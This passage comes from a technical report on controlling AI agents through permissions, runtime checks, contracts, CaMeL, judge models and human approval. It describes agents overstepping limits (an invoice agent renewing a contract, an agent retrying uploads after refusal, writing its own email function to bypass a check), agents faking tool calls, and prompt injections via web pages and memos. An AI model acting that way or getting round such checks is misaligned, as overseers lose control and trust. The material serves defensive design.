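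| Code runner | A sandbox with no network and a temporary folder | Install missing software or keep files for the next run |
| Email sender | A draft saved in the director's folder | Send the report or answer questions about it |

The new design is much safer by both tests. The agent still reads private data, because revenue totals may be confidential, but it no longer reads text from outside the company and can no longer communicate externally. It can change state only by saving files in two folders. The worst it can now do by itself is produce a misleading draft, rather than leak customers' bank details.

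A misleading draft can still do harm if the director believes it. Limiting the agent's tools has also moved some work back to people. Keeping the agent away from bank details seems worth two hours a year of an analyst's time investigating odd totals. But a company with hundreds of branches that finds odd totals every week may prefer to give a separate, closely supervised agent access to individual records.

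### Whether a limited agent is worth having

For this report, a fixed program could probably do nearly everything the redesigned agent still does. The company should then use the fixed program, which is easier to test and has fewer ways to go wrong.

The same limits make agents useless for other jobs. Bowley argues in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how severely the trifecta restricts useful agents. Private data includes invoices and staff files, and untrusted inputs include customers' emails and suppliers' documents. An agent that answers customers' questions about their accounts therefore needs all three parts of the trifecta. Meta acknowledges that some uses people want don't fit its rule well, especially background work where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

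Excessive restrictions carry a security risk too. OpenAI warns that employees may turn to less controlled tools if the approved ones make legitimate work difficult. OpenAI sells agents and benefits from their wider use, but the warning is plausible, because isolating an agent does little to protect customer records if staff paste the same records into a personal account.

These are good reasons to fit the limits to the job, but not to start with broad access. The Five Eyes agencies recommend introducing agents in stages and increasing their access and autonomy as evidence accumulates. A customer-service agent could begin by drafting replies for staff to send. By the rule of three, 300 carefully checked drafts with no serious errors would suggest a serious-error rate below about 1%, and the company could then let the agent send replies to routine questions. The drafts would provide no evidence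 about how the agent handles refunds, so the company would need to test that separately.

Starting small reduces the time the agent saves at first, but it gives the company evidence it would otherwise get only from mistakes in live use. For jobs that need all three parts of the trifecta, the company will need checks on individual actions as well as limits on access.

### What permissions cannot express

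Permissions record which actions an agent can take on which systems, but not why it should take them. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and discovers that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent can't continue processing invoices without the service, so it tries to renew the subscription. The supplier is on the approved list and the price is below the payment limit, so the payment system's rules allow the renewal.

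But nobody asked the agent to agree to a contract. An employee would probably recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask a manager. A conventional program would stop because its rules didn't cover renewals. The agent may infer that the renewal is part of its job, and every permission it has will support that conclusion.

The operator could require each payment to match an approved purchase order, which would stop this renewal. But somebody has to foresee a problem to write a rule against it, and agents are most useful in situations that nobody has fully planned for. Even a very detailed permission can't establish whether an approved invoice is for goods that arrived, and a fixed permission can't take account of what the agent did earlier in the run. OpenAI's solution lets routine invoices through and requires an independent decision on any new commitment. Whoever or whatever makes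 that decision needs to know the agent's task as well as the supplier and the price.

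## Checking each action before it is carried out

Unlike a fixed permission, a check that runs just before each action can take into account the agent's task and everything the agent has done so far in the run. A check that runs outside the agent and can block, narrow or hold an action is a form of runtime enforcement.

### Where the check sits

The model proposes an action and the harness performs it, so the natural place for a check is between the two. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) intercepts the agent's loop at three points: before a tool runs, after it returns a result, and when the agent finishes. Microsoft's 2026 Agent Control Specification has eight such points, including one before and one after the call to the model. Later checks can keep a poisoned result from reaching the model or a bad draft from reaching the user. But if the action is sending an email or making a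 payment, only the check before the tool runs can prevent the harm.

Many agent frameworks run their checks inside the agent's own program. Kaptein and colleagues object that an agent able to write code could write its own function for sending email and so bypass the email tool that the check monitors. An agent might do this without hostile intent, just to get round an email tool that returns an error. A security team also can't update or audit a check independently if it is part of each agent's code.

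Checking emails in a separate process only helps if the agent can't reach the mail server directly. The guarantees in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) hold only if every relevant effect passes through the monitor. For email, only the checking service should have the mail server's password, and the sandbox should block direct connections to the server. Even then, the guarantees don't cover information hidden inside permitted content, such as an account number encoded in the colours of a chart.

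AgentSpec only partly meets this condition. Wang and colleagues built it into the function that runs the agent loop in LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. The model can't skip that function by choosing different words, but an operator would still have to run any code the agent executes in a separate process from the check.

### One email, step by step

Suppose the company gives the reporting agent its database and email tools back, because an outside consultant now reviews the figures each quarter. On one run, a regional total looks odd. The agent opens customers' records, reads their bank details, and proposes an email to the consultant with a spreadsheet attached.

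Before sending anything, the harness assembles a record for the check. In Microsoft's specification, the record contains the point in the loop, the tool's name and clearance, the proposed arguments (here the address, text and attachment) and any classifier findings. It also contains a snapshot of the wider situation, which can include the user's role, earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of the data and any approvals. The harness should fill this in from its own log, because the agent's account of what it has read may be wrong.

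A policy engine then evaluates the company's path policy, which requires approval for any outside message once a run has read bank details. The log shows the query and the address is external, so the rule applies. The engine could return four verdicts:

- **Allow:** the harness sends the email as written. This would be right if the agent had read only revenue totals.
- **Block:** the harness discards the email and returns a refusal, which the model reads on its next pass.
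- **Narrow:** the harness changes the action, for example by removing the spreadsheet. It should tell the agent, which may otherwise report that the consultant has the spreadsheet.
- **Hold:** the email waits until the finance director decides.

Under this rule, the harness must hold the message for the director's approval. If she approves it, the harness must send exactly the message she saw. Checking only the attachment's file name is not enough, because the agent could change the file's contents after the check and before the message is sent.

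Microsoft's own example uses a simpler rule that denies any email to an external recipient, so the engine needs only the address. The engine stores nothing between calls, so the snapshot must include any earlier actions that a rule depends on. If the harness leaves the bank-details query out of the snapshot, the engine will treat the email as harmless and nobody will get an error message.

The check itself may also break. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* fails closed, meaning that an error in the check blocks the action. That is the right choice for a payment, but a fault in the policy engine can then stop every agent that depends on it. A company might reasonably let harmless internal searches continue during such a fault.

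### Rules for a single agent

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, conditions and an enforcement. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, substitute another action or make the model reconsider. For the reporting agent, the trigger would be use of the email tool, and the conditions would be an outside address and an earlier query for bank details.

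Wang and colleagues tested programming agents on RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agents refused many of these, but proposed to run code in 422 cases. AgentSpec flagged 333 of them, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report that it caught more than 90%, which is consistent with these counts if two categories are excluded, leaving 333 of 364, or 91%. In those two categories, the agents ran 58 programs that did not contain the fault the agents had been asked to write, so there was nothing to catch.

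Most of the remaining misses were side-channel vulnerabilities, in which a program leaks a secret indirectly, for example through how long it takes to run. AgentSpec flagged only 3 of the 25 cases in this category. Wang and colleagues also inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless. About one alarm in six would therefore have interrupted someone unnecessarily, even though every request in the test was risky.

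The second test used simulated household robots and also measured lost work. Without AgentSpec, the robots carried out hazardous instructions in up to 79% of cases, depending on the hazard. With it, they carried out none in any of the ten hazard categories. They completed 54.3% of the safe tasks, down from 58.6%, so the rules prevented about one in every 13 safe tasks that the robots would otherwise have finished. That loss seems acceptable when a robot might otherwise pour water on a laptop, but less so for an agent that only drafts text.

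Evaluating the conditions took about 3 milliseconds for the programming agents, whose runs averaged 25 seconds, and 1 millisecond for the robots, whose runs averaged 10 seconds. Those figures leave out any time spent waiting for a person or for a model to reconsider.

Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so these results are better evidence that rules work on foreseen risks than that people will foresee the right ones. Operators aren't given a list of risks, and in OpenAI's example nobody had foreseen that the invoice agent would renew a subscription.

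Wang and colleagues tested whether a language model could write the missing rules. They gave OpenAI's o1, a model now long out of date, a tenth of the risky cases as examples, and the rules it wrote caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. Some rules covered only the sensitive files named in the examples and missed similar ones. Others were far too broad. For example, a requirement about pouring liquids safely became a ban on pouring, which would also stop a robot from watering a houseplant.

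For the robots, the paper gives 95.56% as both the precision of the generated rules and the share of risky cases they caught, but it also reports a recall of 70.96%. Recall normally means the share of risky cases caught, so it is safer to plan around the lower figure. A newer model would probably write better rules, but someone should still test them on both harmless and dangerous tasks.

### Contracts with a probability attached

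A rule describes one forbidden action. A contract sets out everything an agent must do and must not do, including how it should recover from small lapses. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, define one as

C = (P, I_hard, I_soft, G_hard, G_soft, R)

P contains the conditions that must hold at the start. The invariants I must stay true throughout, and the governance policies G limit actions such as spending and tool use. Each comes in a hard form, where a single violation breaches the contract, and a soft form, where the agent may recover. R lists the corrective actions for soft violations.

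For the reporting agent, a hard policy could forbid sending bank details outside the company, and a soft invariant could require every total to include a currency. A software evaluator checks these constraints at each step. It stores nothing between steps, so a constraint that depends on earlier queries works only if the current state records those queries.

The contract also comes with a measure of how reliably an agent keeps it. An agent satisfies the contract at level (p, δ, k) over a session of T steps if

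Pr[no hard violation at any step up to T] ≥ p

Pr[whenever the soft score falls below 1 − δ, it recovers within k steps] ≥ p

The soft score is the share of soft constraints the agent currently satisfies. With five soft constraints and δ = 0.2, the agent may break one of them indefinitely, but if it breaks two, it must repair at least one within k steps.

The probability p is a claim about the agent that the operator has to estimate from runs, and it doesn't block any action. At p = 0.99, a company running 1,000 sessions a day could have a hard violation in ten of them and still be within the guarantee. If the violation is a leak of bank details, the company needs the check that stops the email, and p is useful mainly for judging how often that check will have to block an action.

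Guarantees get much weaker when several agents work together. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 717 missions in which four agents based on the same model worked on the same task. All four kept their contracts in 53.3% of missions, but the researchers could certify a rate of only 24.6% from data on single agents and pairs. Adding data on groups of three raised this to 41.2%. The method is deliberately cautious because it assumes nothing about whether the agents fail together. With only the individual success rates, the researchers could certify nothing once those rates averaged below 75%.

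*WebAgents* (2026) tested whether software can enforce contracts as written. The researchers injected 716 violations into two kinds of workflow, one that prepared meeting agendas and one that reviewed literature. The system blocked every violation and accepted all 295 harmless runs that followed the same paths. When the researchers removed individual components, violations of the kind each one checked for got through. All 716 violations were variations on 61 templates aimed at guarantees that the contract declared, and the test used stand-ins for outside services. The result is therefore good evidence that the software enforces a contract correctly, but the contract may still leave out something important.

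A contract can also depend on something outside the agent. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a refund agent with an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. In the paper's notation, an agent M meets its contract if

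⟦M⟧ ⊆ G ∪ Ā

Here ⟦M⟧ is the set of all tool-call sequences the agent can produce, G is the set of sequences that honour the guarantee, and Ā is the set in which the assumption fails. If the assumption fails, the agent therefore keeps its contract whatever it does. For example, if the policy service wrongly authorises a refund of £50,000, the agent doesn't breach its contract by paying it, so somebody has to monitor the assumptions too.

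### Separating the plan from untrusted data

Rules and contracts permit or block each action the model proposes. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), instead limits how untrusted text can influence the proposal. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. A separate interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

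For the quarterly report, the program might fetch the regional totals, use the second model to read the exchange rate from a web page, convert the totals and email the result to the finance director. If the page contains an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the second model may well be fooled, but it can only return a value, which cannot add a step to the program.

An attacker can still do harm by planting a false value in an otherwise correct program. Suppose the director asks the agent to send the report to the consultant named in a memo, and an attacker has changed the address in the memo. The program would follow her instructions but send the report to the wrong address. CaMeL's interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and keeps those labels when the program combines values. Before the program sends the email, a policy can block an address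 that came from an untrusted document, or block bank details from going to anyone not cleared to read them.

On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Bhagwatkar and colleagues used to test input filters, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these protections, compared with 84% for an agent without them. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, so it costs more and takes longer. CaMeL's design makes some of the additional failures unavoidable. For example, if a user asks an agent to read an email and do whatever it requests, the agent can't write the program before it has read the email.

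A seven-point drop is modest for protection that doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. But CaMeL protects only against a specific kind of attack. A web page can still supply a false exchange rate, and the first model can still write a program that does more than the user wanted. CaMeL would have done little to protect the database at Replit, because no untrusted text was involved.

Labels also tend to spread. A total computed from restricted records is restricted, and so are the paragraph that quotes it and the report that contains the paragraph. Coarse labelling makes this worse. Suppose one document in 20 is restricted, and a system restricts everything an agent writes after reading such a document. An agent that reads 30 documents then has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95^30) of having its later writing restricted. Staff will soon ask for exceptions, and granting them for everything removes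 the protection.

CaMeL labels individual values instead of the whole conversation, so its labels spread more slowly. A company also needs a trusted way to remove labels. For example, a fixed program could add up sales by region and release only totals that cover at least 100 customers. A person could decide what to release instead, but that adds another approval that needs careful review.

### Approving a plan in advance

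CaMeL writes the agent's plan as a program before the agent reads any untrusted data, so a policy engine or a person can examine the whole plan at once. If the plan looks wrong, such as one to open bank details and then email a consultant, it can be rejected before any work begins, whereas checking each step as it comes can leave work half-finished.

Approving a plan in advance works well when the agent follows it, but most agents revise their plans as they go, for example when the usual source of exchange rates is down or a total looks odd. If each step of a 20-step plan had a 5% chance of producing a result that made the agent change the plan, only 36% of runs (0.95^20) would follow the approved plan to the end. The runs that departed from it would be the unusual ones, where a check is most valuable.

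Requiring fresh approval for every change solves this but creates many more requests, mostly about trivial matters. A better compromise is to approve limits along with the plan: which tools the agent may use, which data it may read and whom it may contact. The agent could then switch to another approved source of exchange rates without asking, but it would need the plan reviewed again before opening customers' records. The harness should check each action against these limits when the agent proposes it.

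### Asking a second model

None of these designs would reliably catch the subscription renewal, because stopping it requires a judgement about what the task includes. A second language model can make that judgement if the harness prompts it with the task and the proposed action, and has it assess whether the user would have expected the action. The second model might well reject the renewal on the grounds that paying invoices doesn't include signing a contract, even if nobody had written a rule about contracts.

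Xiang, Zheng and colleagues built an early version called *GuardAgent* (2024), which reads a company's safety requirements and writes code to check another agent's actions against them. It decided correctly in over 98% of cases for an agent handling medical records but only 83% for one operating websites. These results come from old models, and separate figures for the share of harmful actions allowed and the share of harmless ones blocked would be more useful to a buyer than a combined accuracy score.

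A judge is also slower than a rule. If it takes three seconds per action, it adds two and a half minutes to a run with 50 tool calls, while 50 AgentSpec checks would add less than a fifth of a second. So it makes sense to use fixed rules for the clear cases and the judge only for actions that are consequential and hard to classify.

The judge may make the same mistake as the agent, which is the harder problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how often models fail together. They ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another, on retail and finance tasks such as applying a refund policy or enforcing a transaction limit. Fixed code scored the results. In a third of the missions, both agents used the same model, Mistral Small. At least one agent failed in 2,418 of those missions, and both failed in 2,177 of these 2,418 (90.0%).

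The same data can be used to calculate how often the second agent also failed when the first one had, which is closer to what an operator wants to know.

| Second agent | Its overall failure rate | Its failure rate when the first agent failed |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of Mistral Small | 37% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 12B, from another company | 37% | 87% |
| Ministral 8B, a weaker model from the same company | 51% | 97% |

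Switching to Gemma reduced the overlap only slightly. The weaker model was the worst choice for catching the first agent's errors because it failed so often itself. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that using a different model reliably weakened the association between failures, but choosing one from a different company brought no consistent further benefit.

These agents were doing tasks, not judging each other's actions, and judging can be easier. In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can also cause the second's, though failures were strongly associated in other arrangements where the agents couldn't see each other's work. The models were small. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a judge's misses are independent of the agent's mistakes.

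The agent's explanation can sway the judge towards approving an action it should block, and malicious instructions in the original web page can hijack it. Giving the judge only the user's request, the proposed action and the harness's log reduces both risks, although the judge may then lack a fact that makes an unusual action reasonable.

The designs would treat the reporting and invoice agents' difficult cases differently:

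| Proposed action | Written rule or contract | CaMeL | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email bank details to an outside consultant | Stops it, if the log records the earlier query | Stops it, if the data carries the right label | Probably stops it, but not every time |
| Send a report to an address planted in a memo | Stops it if the address isn't on an approved list | Stops it if policy bars addresses from that source | May accept it if the address looks plausible |
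| Renew a lapsed subscription | Allows it unless somebody foresaw it | Allows it if the plan includes it | May recognise a new commitment |
| Give the director a draft with a wrong total | Allows it | Allows it | May notice, if it can see the ledger |

For most companies, a few fixed rules on money, deletion and outside messages are the sensible place to start, because they require few resources and are easy to test. CaMeL requires more resources, which is easier to justify for an agent that reads a lot of outside text.

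### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

A company that uses agents from five suppliers may have to write the same email rule in five different forms. OWASP describes its *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* as an open foundation that defines how agent platforms expose hooks and enforce safety policies through them, so that a company can write a policy once and use it with agents built on different frameworks.

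Staff at the security company Zenity coordinated the standard's original launch on 27 May 2026, and OWASP announced on 2 September that it had received the standard as a donation. In *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, Fogel (2026) describes a hook as code that the agent's host runs before an action. The hook passes the tool, arguments, identity and earlier turns to a separate "Guardian Agent", which can permit, deny, modify, ask about or defer the action. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor and sells such controls.

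The standard specifies the interface for a "Guardian Agent" and leaves the implementation to each supplier. Although the name suggests a language model, one company's guardian could be a list of fixed rules and another's a model that judges actions. Two products that follow the standard could therefore return different verdicts on the same email, so a buyer still has to ask what makes the decision.

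The Agent Control Standard's launch announcement also describes a common format for recording what agents do and an inventory of the models and tools an agent is using. The inventory could help when an agent gains a new tool during a run, because rules written for the old tools might not cover it.

Version 0.1 of the Agent Control Standard is a public preview. A July 2026 copy of its roadmap leaves two important pieces until version 3: an example agent that supports denying and modifying actions, and the same support in MCP and A2A, the common protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another. A supplier's claim to follow the standard is therefore weak evidence that its product can stop an email. The buyer should ask for a demonstration and ask which standard the supplier means, because Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has the same initials.

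### When a blocked agent tries another route

When an action is refused, the model reads the refusal and chooses again. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can push agents into actions nobody anticipated. If the reporting agent can't email the spreadsheet, it might upload the file to a sharing site, put the figures in a web address or ask another agent to send them. Each attempt may look like sensible persistence. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes looked for another way to upload its package even after reading that the target was live.

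An agent can get around a rule about a tool more easily than a rule about an effect. Under "don't use the email tool", it can still send data out by any other route. "Send nothing outside the company after reading bank details" covers every route, provided that the operator has listed them all and put a check on each one.

A refusal that gives its reason, such as "Blocked: external recipient", helps an agent correct an honest mistake, but it also shows an agent determined to send the message which condition to get around. The refusal can also name a permitted alternative, such as saving the draft for the finance director, so that the agent has a safe way to finish. If the agent keeps trying to reach the consultant, the harness can end the run after two or three refusals. One refusal often results from a misunderstanding, but after several in a row, the next attempt may be one the rules don't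 cover.

Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also cause harm. If the agent has cancelled a customer's old contract and the check then blocks the new one, the customer has neither. For linked actions like these, the harness should check the whole group before it carries out the first.

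## Designing human approval that catches errors

When a policy engine holds an email, someone has to decide whether to release it. Kaptein and colleagues argue that this decision is just another step in the run. The policy has to specify when the agent must ask for approval, what the approver is told about the run so far, and what the agent may do once it has approval. If the company gets these wrong, the approver may receive more requests than anyone can read, or may approve a last step that looks harmless without seeing that the run has already broken a rule.

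### How often people catch a bad request

Most measurements of human approval come from programming, where agents routinely ask before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading, because if 499 of every 500 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of them.

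A more informative test of human approval is to slip in a request that people should refuse. Anthropic hired a research vendor to do this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, a language model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

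Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check its default, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. But the gap is very large. The testers would also have added little to the automatic check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

People who check an agent's output carefully can still be careless about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This is serious because a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code they review afterwards. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more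 often than the others. The sample wasn't representative, so the 61% is only a rough guide.

Scrutiny can also decline as a reviewer gains experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions on code changes that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain this best, though some of the extra trust may have been deserved.

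Some users let agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that the user had done this in 80 of them. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the agent. But the interruption rate doesn't show how often users stopped something dangerous, because the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

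*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) objects that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, which is also true of Anthropic's experiment. A company's own staff may not catch exactly 13.6%, but the company has no good reason to assume that they would catch nearly everything.

### The approval budget

Suppose the company now runs the reporting agent for all its branches, and the agent makes 200 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, the reviewer spends 100 minutes a day on them. If one request in 500 is harmful, she sees one every two and a half days, or 100 in a year of 250 working days. At the testers' rate, she would stop about 14 and approve the other 86. She might well do worse, because most of each day's requests come after the fiftieth.

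The company could instead send her only actions that are irreversible or reach outside the company. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls from its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the reporting agent would take fewer than two irreversible actions a day. But this agent sends a lot of email, so suppose ten requests a day qualify and that they include 80% of the harmful ones.

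| | Every request | Irreversible or external only |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 200 | 10 |
| Time for each, in 100 minutes a day | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Share that are harmful | 1 in 500 | About 1 in 31 |
| How often the reviewer meets a harmful one | Every 2.5 days | About every 3 days |
| Harmful actions a year that nobody reviews | None | 20 |

A reviewer with ten minutes can open the attachment and look up the recipient before approving a message. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who found and fixed a hidden defect in an agent's code spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. This doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more errors, because some of the extra time went into the repair, but it does suggest that 30 seconds is too short to review anything difficult.

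The drawback is that nobody reviews 20 harmful actions a year. They are internal and reversible, so the company can repair the damage if it notices. To stop as many harmful actions as before, the reviewer would have to catch only 17% of the 80 harmful requests she still sees. But that figure depends heavily on the assumption that the ten requests include 80% of the harmful ones. If they included only 20%, she would have to catch 68% of those. The company should check its own logs to see where harmful actions occur before it decides which actions to exempt from review.

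An automatic check can also filter which requests reach the reviewer. In an earlier test, Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. At those rates, it would stop about one of the reporting agent's 200 requests a day. Nearly 30% of the stopped requests would be harmful, and the check would miss about 17 other harmful requests a year. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%, and the test covered programming tasks, so the rates may differ for the reporting agent.

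A sensible arrangement for this agent is a fixed rule that sends every payment and external message to a person for approval, with an automatic check for everything else. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Agents of similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer who compares only accuracy won't see that difference in staff time.

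### Approving plans and steps

People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figures don't show that they catch danger more often in plans than in single actions.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments on when an agent should ask for approval. In one, by Zhou and colleagues, 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task rather than only at the end. In the other, Yan had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model's review, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules participants wrote blocked less overreach than either approving each action or relying on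 a model's review. However, approving actions as they came up did not eliminate overreach, because people had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

The director could therefore approve the reporting agent's plan and limits at the start, then each outside message separately. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone, so waiting for the finished report would be a mistake, and by then the agent may already have emailed the consultant.

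### Choosing the approver

An approver's knowledge of the work matters more than her knowledge of AI. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the exact rates are uncertain, but the pattern is what one would expect. To approve supplier payments, a company should choose somebody who knows how to check a supplier's record.

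It helps if the approver isn't the one waiting for the job to finish. A second approver may also help with large payments, provided the two look at different evidence. If both read the same misleading summary, the second approval adds little. Short shifts also seem sensible because Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 prompts, though Anthropic didn't test whether breaks restore attention.

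### What the approver sees

The approval screen should take its facts from the system that will carry out the action. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. During one pizza order, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to the shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two. An approval screen that listed the contents of the shop's cart would have shown the mistake.

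For a supplier payment, the payment system should show the approver the account that will receive the money, the account in the supplier's record and the date that record last changed. If a false memory entry leads the agent to report that it has verified the supplier's details, the approver can still see that the two account numbers differ. The agent's explanation can appear lower down, marked as unverified, because it may help her decide what to check. If a fraudster has changed the supplier's record, the numbers will match, so she should confirm any recent change by calling the supplier on a number she already had.

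The screen should also show an action's effect, which may not be clear from the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 incidents partly to uninformative approval prompts. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. For a deletion, the storage system should show what will be deleted and whether a backup will survive. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend showing whether an action is reversible. If no system can calculate the effect in advance, as when a script downloads more code from the internet, the screen should show that the effect is unknown, and the agent should run the script in a sandbox or not at all.

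Anthropic's automatic check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the check became worse at catching overreach. This evidence is about a language model, but an agent can persuade a human approver too.

Presenting the agent's own account more clearly isn't enough for people to catch its errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a new screen that listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one, and linked them to screenshots. Twelve participants judged a total of 48 answers with the old screen and 48 with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. They judged 35 correctly with the old screen and 37 with the new one.

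The published averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen. When they did, their confidence averaged 3.6 out of 7 with the old screen and 4.8 with the new one. Participants identified wrong answers faster with the new screen, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But the marks came from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement it had wrongly assessed as met got a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that listing and summarising an agent's steps creates an "illusion of accountability". They didn't test a screen with independent evidence, so it is still unknown how much that would improve people's decisions.

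### What an approval permits

An approval should cover only the action on the screen, and it should expire. Anthropic found that when its check missed a dangerous action, the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to it. In one example, it treated a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the request hadn't mentioned. It also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. If the finance director approves an email to the consultant, the harness should record the recipient, the exact file and the approval's expiry time, and require new approval for anything else.

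Tired users tend to grant broad permissions. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. If the log shows hundreds of harmless requests for the same regional total, the agent's owner can write a narrow rule that allows that query. It is better to write the rule between jobs than during one.

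A refusal can be ambiguous too. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. The director might refuse an email because the attached spreadsheet contains bank details, or because the consultant no longer works for the company. In the first case, the agent can try again with a different file. In the second, the harness should block every way of contacting the consultant, not just email.

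### OWASP's mitigations

In *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*, Velida quotes nine mitigations for this risk from OWASP's agentic top ten and applies them to an agent he built to answer questions about his health data. Several of the mitigations concern approval, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The first is explicit confirmation, including approval in several steps, before an agent opens sensitive data or does anything risky. Confirmation stops some harmful actions, since 143 of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, but the same experiment is strong evidence against using it as the main safeguard. A second click on the same screen gives the approver no new information, so extra steps help only if each involves a different check.

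Risk cues, such as a red border or a warning about an unverified source, have more direct support. In the HAT-Lab study, despite its flaws, people noticed attacks more often when they saw alerts. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people readily spotted visible failures, but the extra caution that followed faded quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came immediately after a visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest putting the cue on the risky request itself rather than giving a general warning at the start of the day. Facts such as a new recipient should trigger the cue, rather than the agent's reported confidence, which may be high even when the agent is wrong.

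Records that nobody can alter let an investigator establish what happened, though they won't help an approver spot a bad payment. This matters because agents in the Hugging Face incident faked some of their tool calls. Velida acknowledges that administrators could change his agent's records, and suggests storage that allows writing but not editing. The company should also save the screen the approver saw, or nobody will be able to tell whether the fault was visible.

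Separating preview from effect means that nothing changes or leaves the system while the approver is deciding. The quoted guidance would block network calls during a preview. We don't need an experiment to justify the separation, because an approver can still refuse an action that hasn't happened. But the separation doesn't improve the approver's decision. For example, Velida's agent can only read data, so all its output is in effect a preview, yet he could still change his diet because of a wrong figure.

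The advice on language is to avoid persuasive or emotional wording and to summarise risks in plain words that the model didn't write. Velida's agent, for example, should give an average step count and the target without praising the user for a great week. Support for this advice is indirect and comes from the persuasion experiments described earlier. Plain wording is still worth adopting because it takes almost no effort and leaves the approver less to read.

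### Responsibility for a missed fault

Companies sometimes hold whoever approved an action responsible for what follows. But a log can prove, for example, that a finance director clicked "approve" without proving that she could have known what was wrong.

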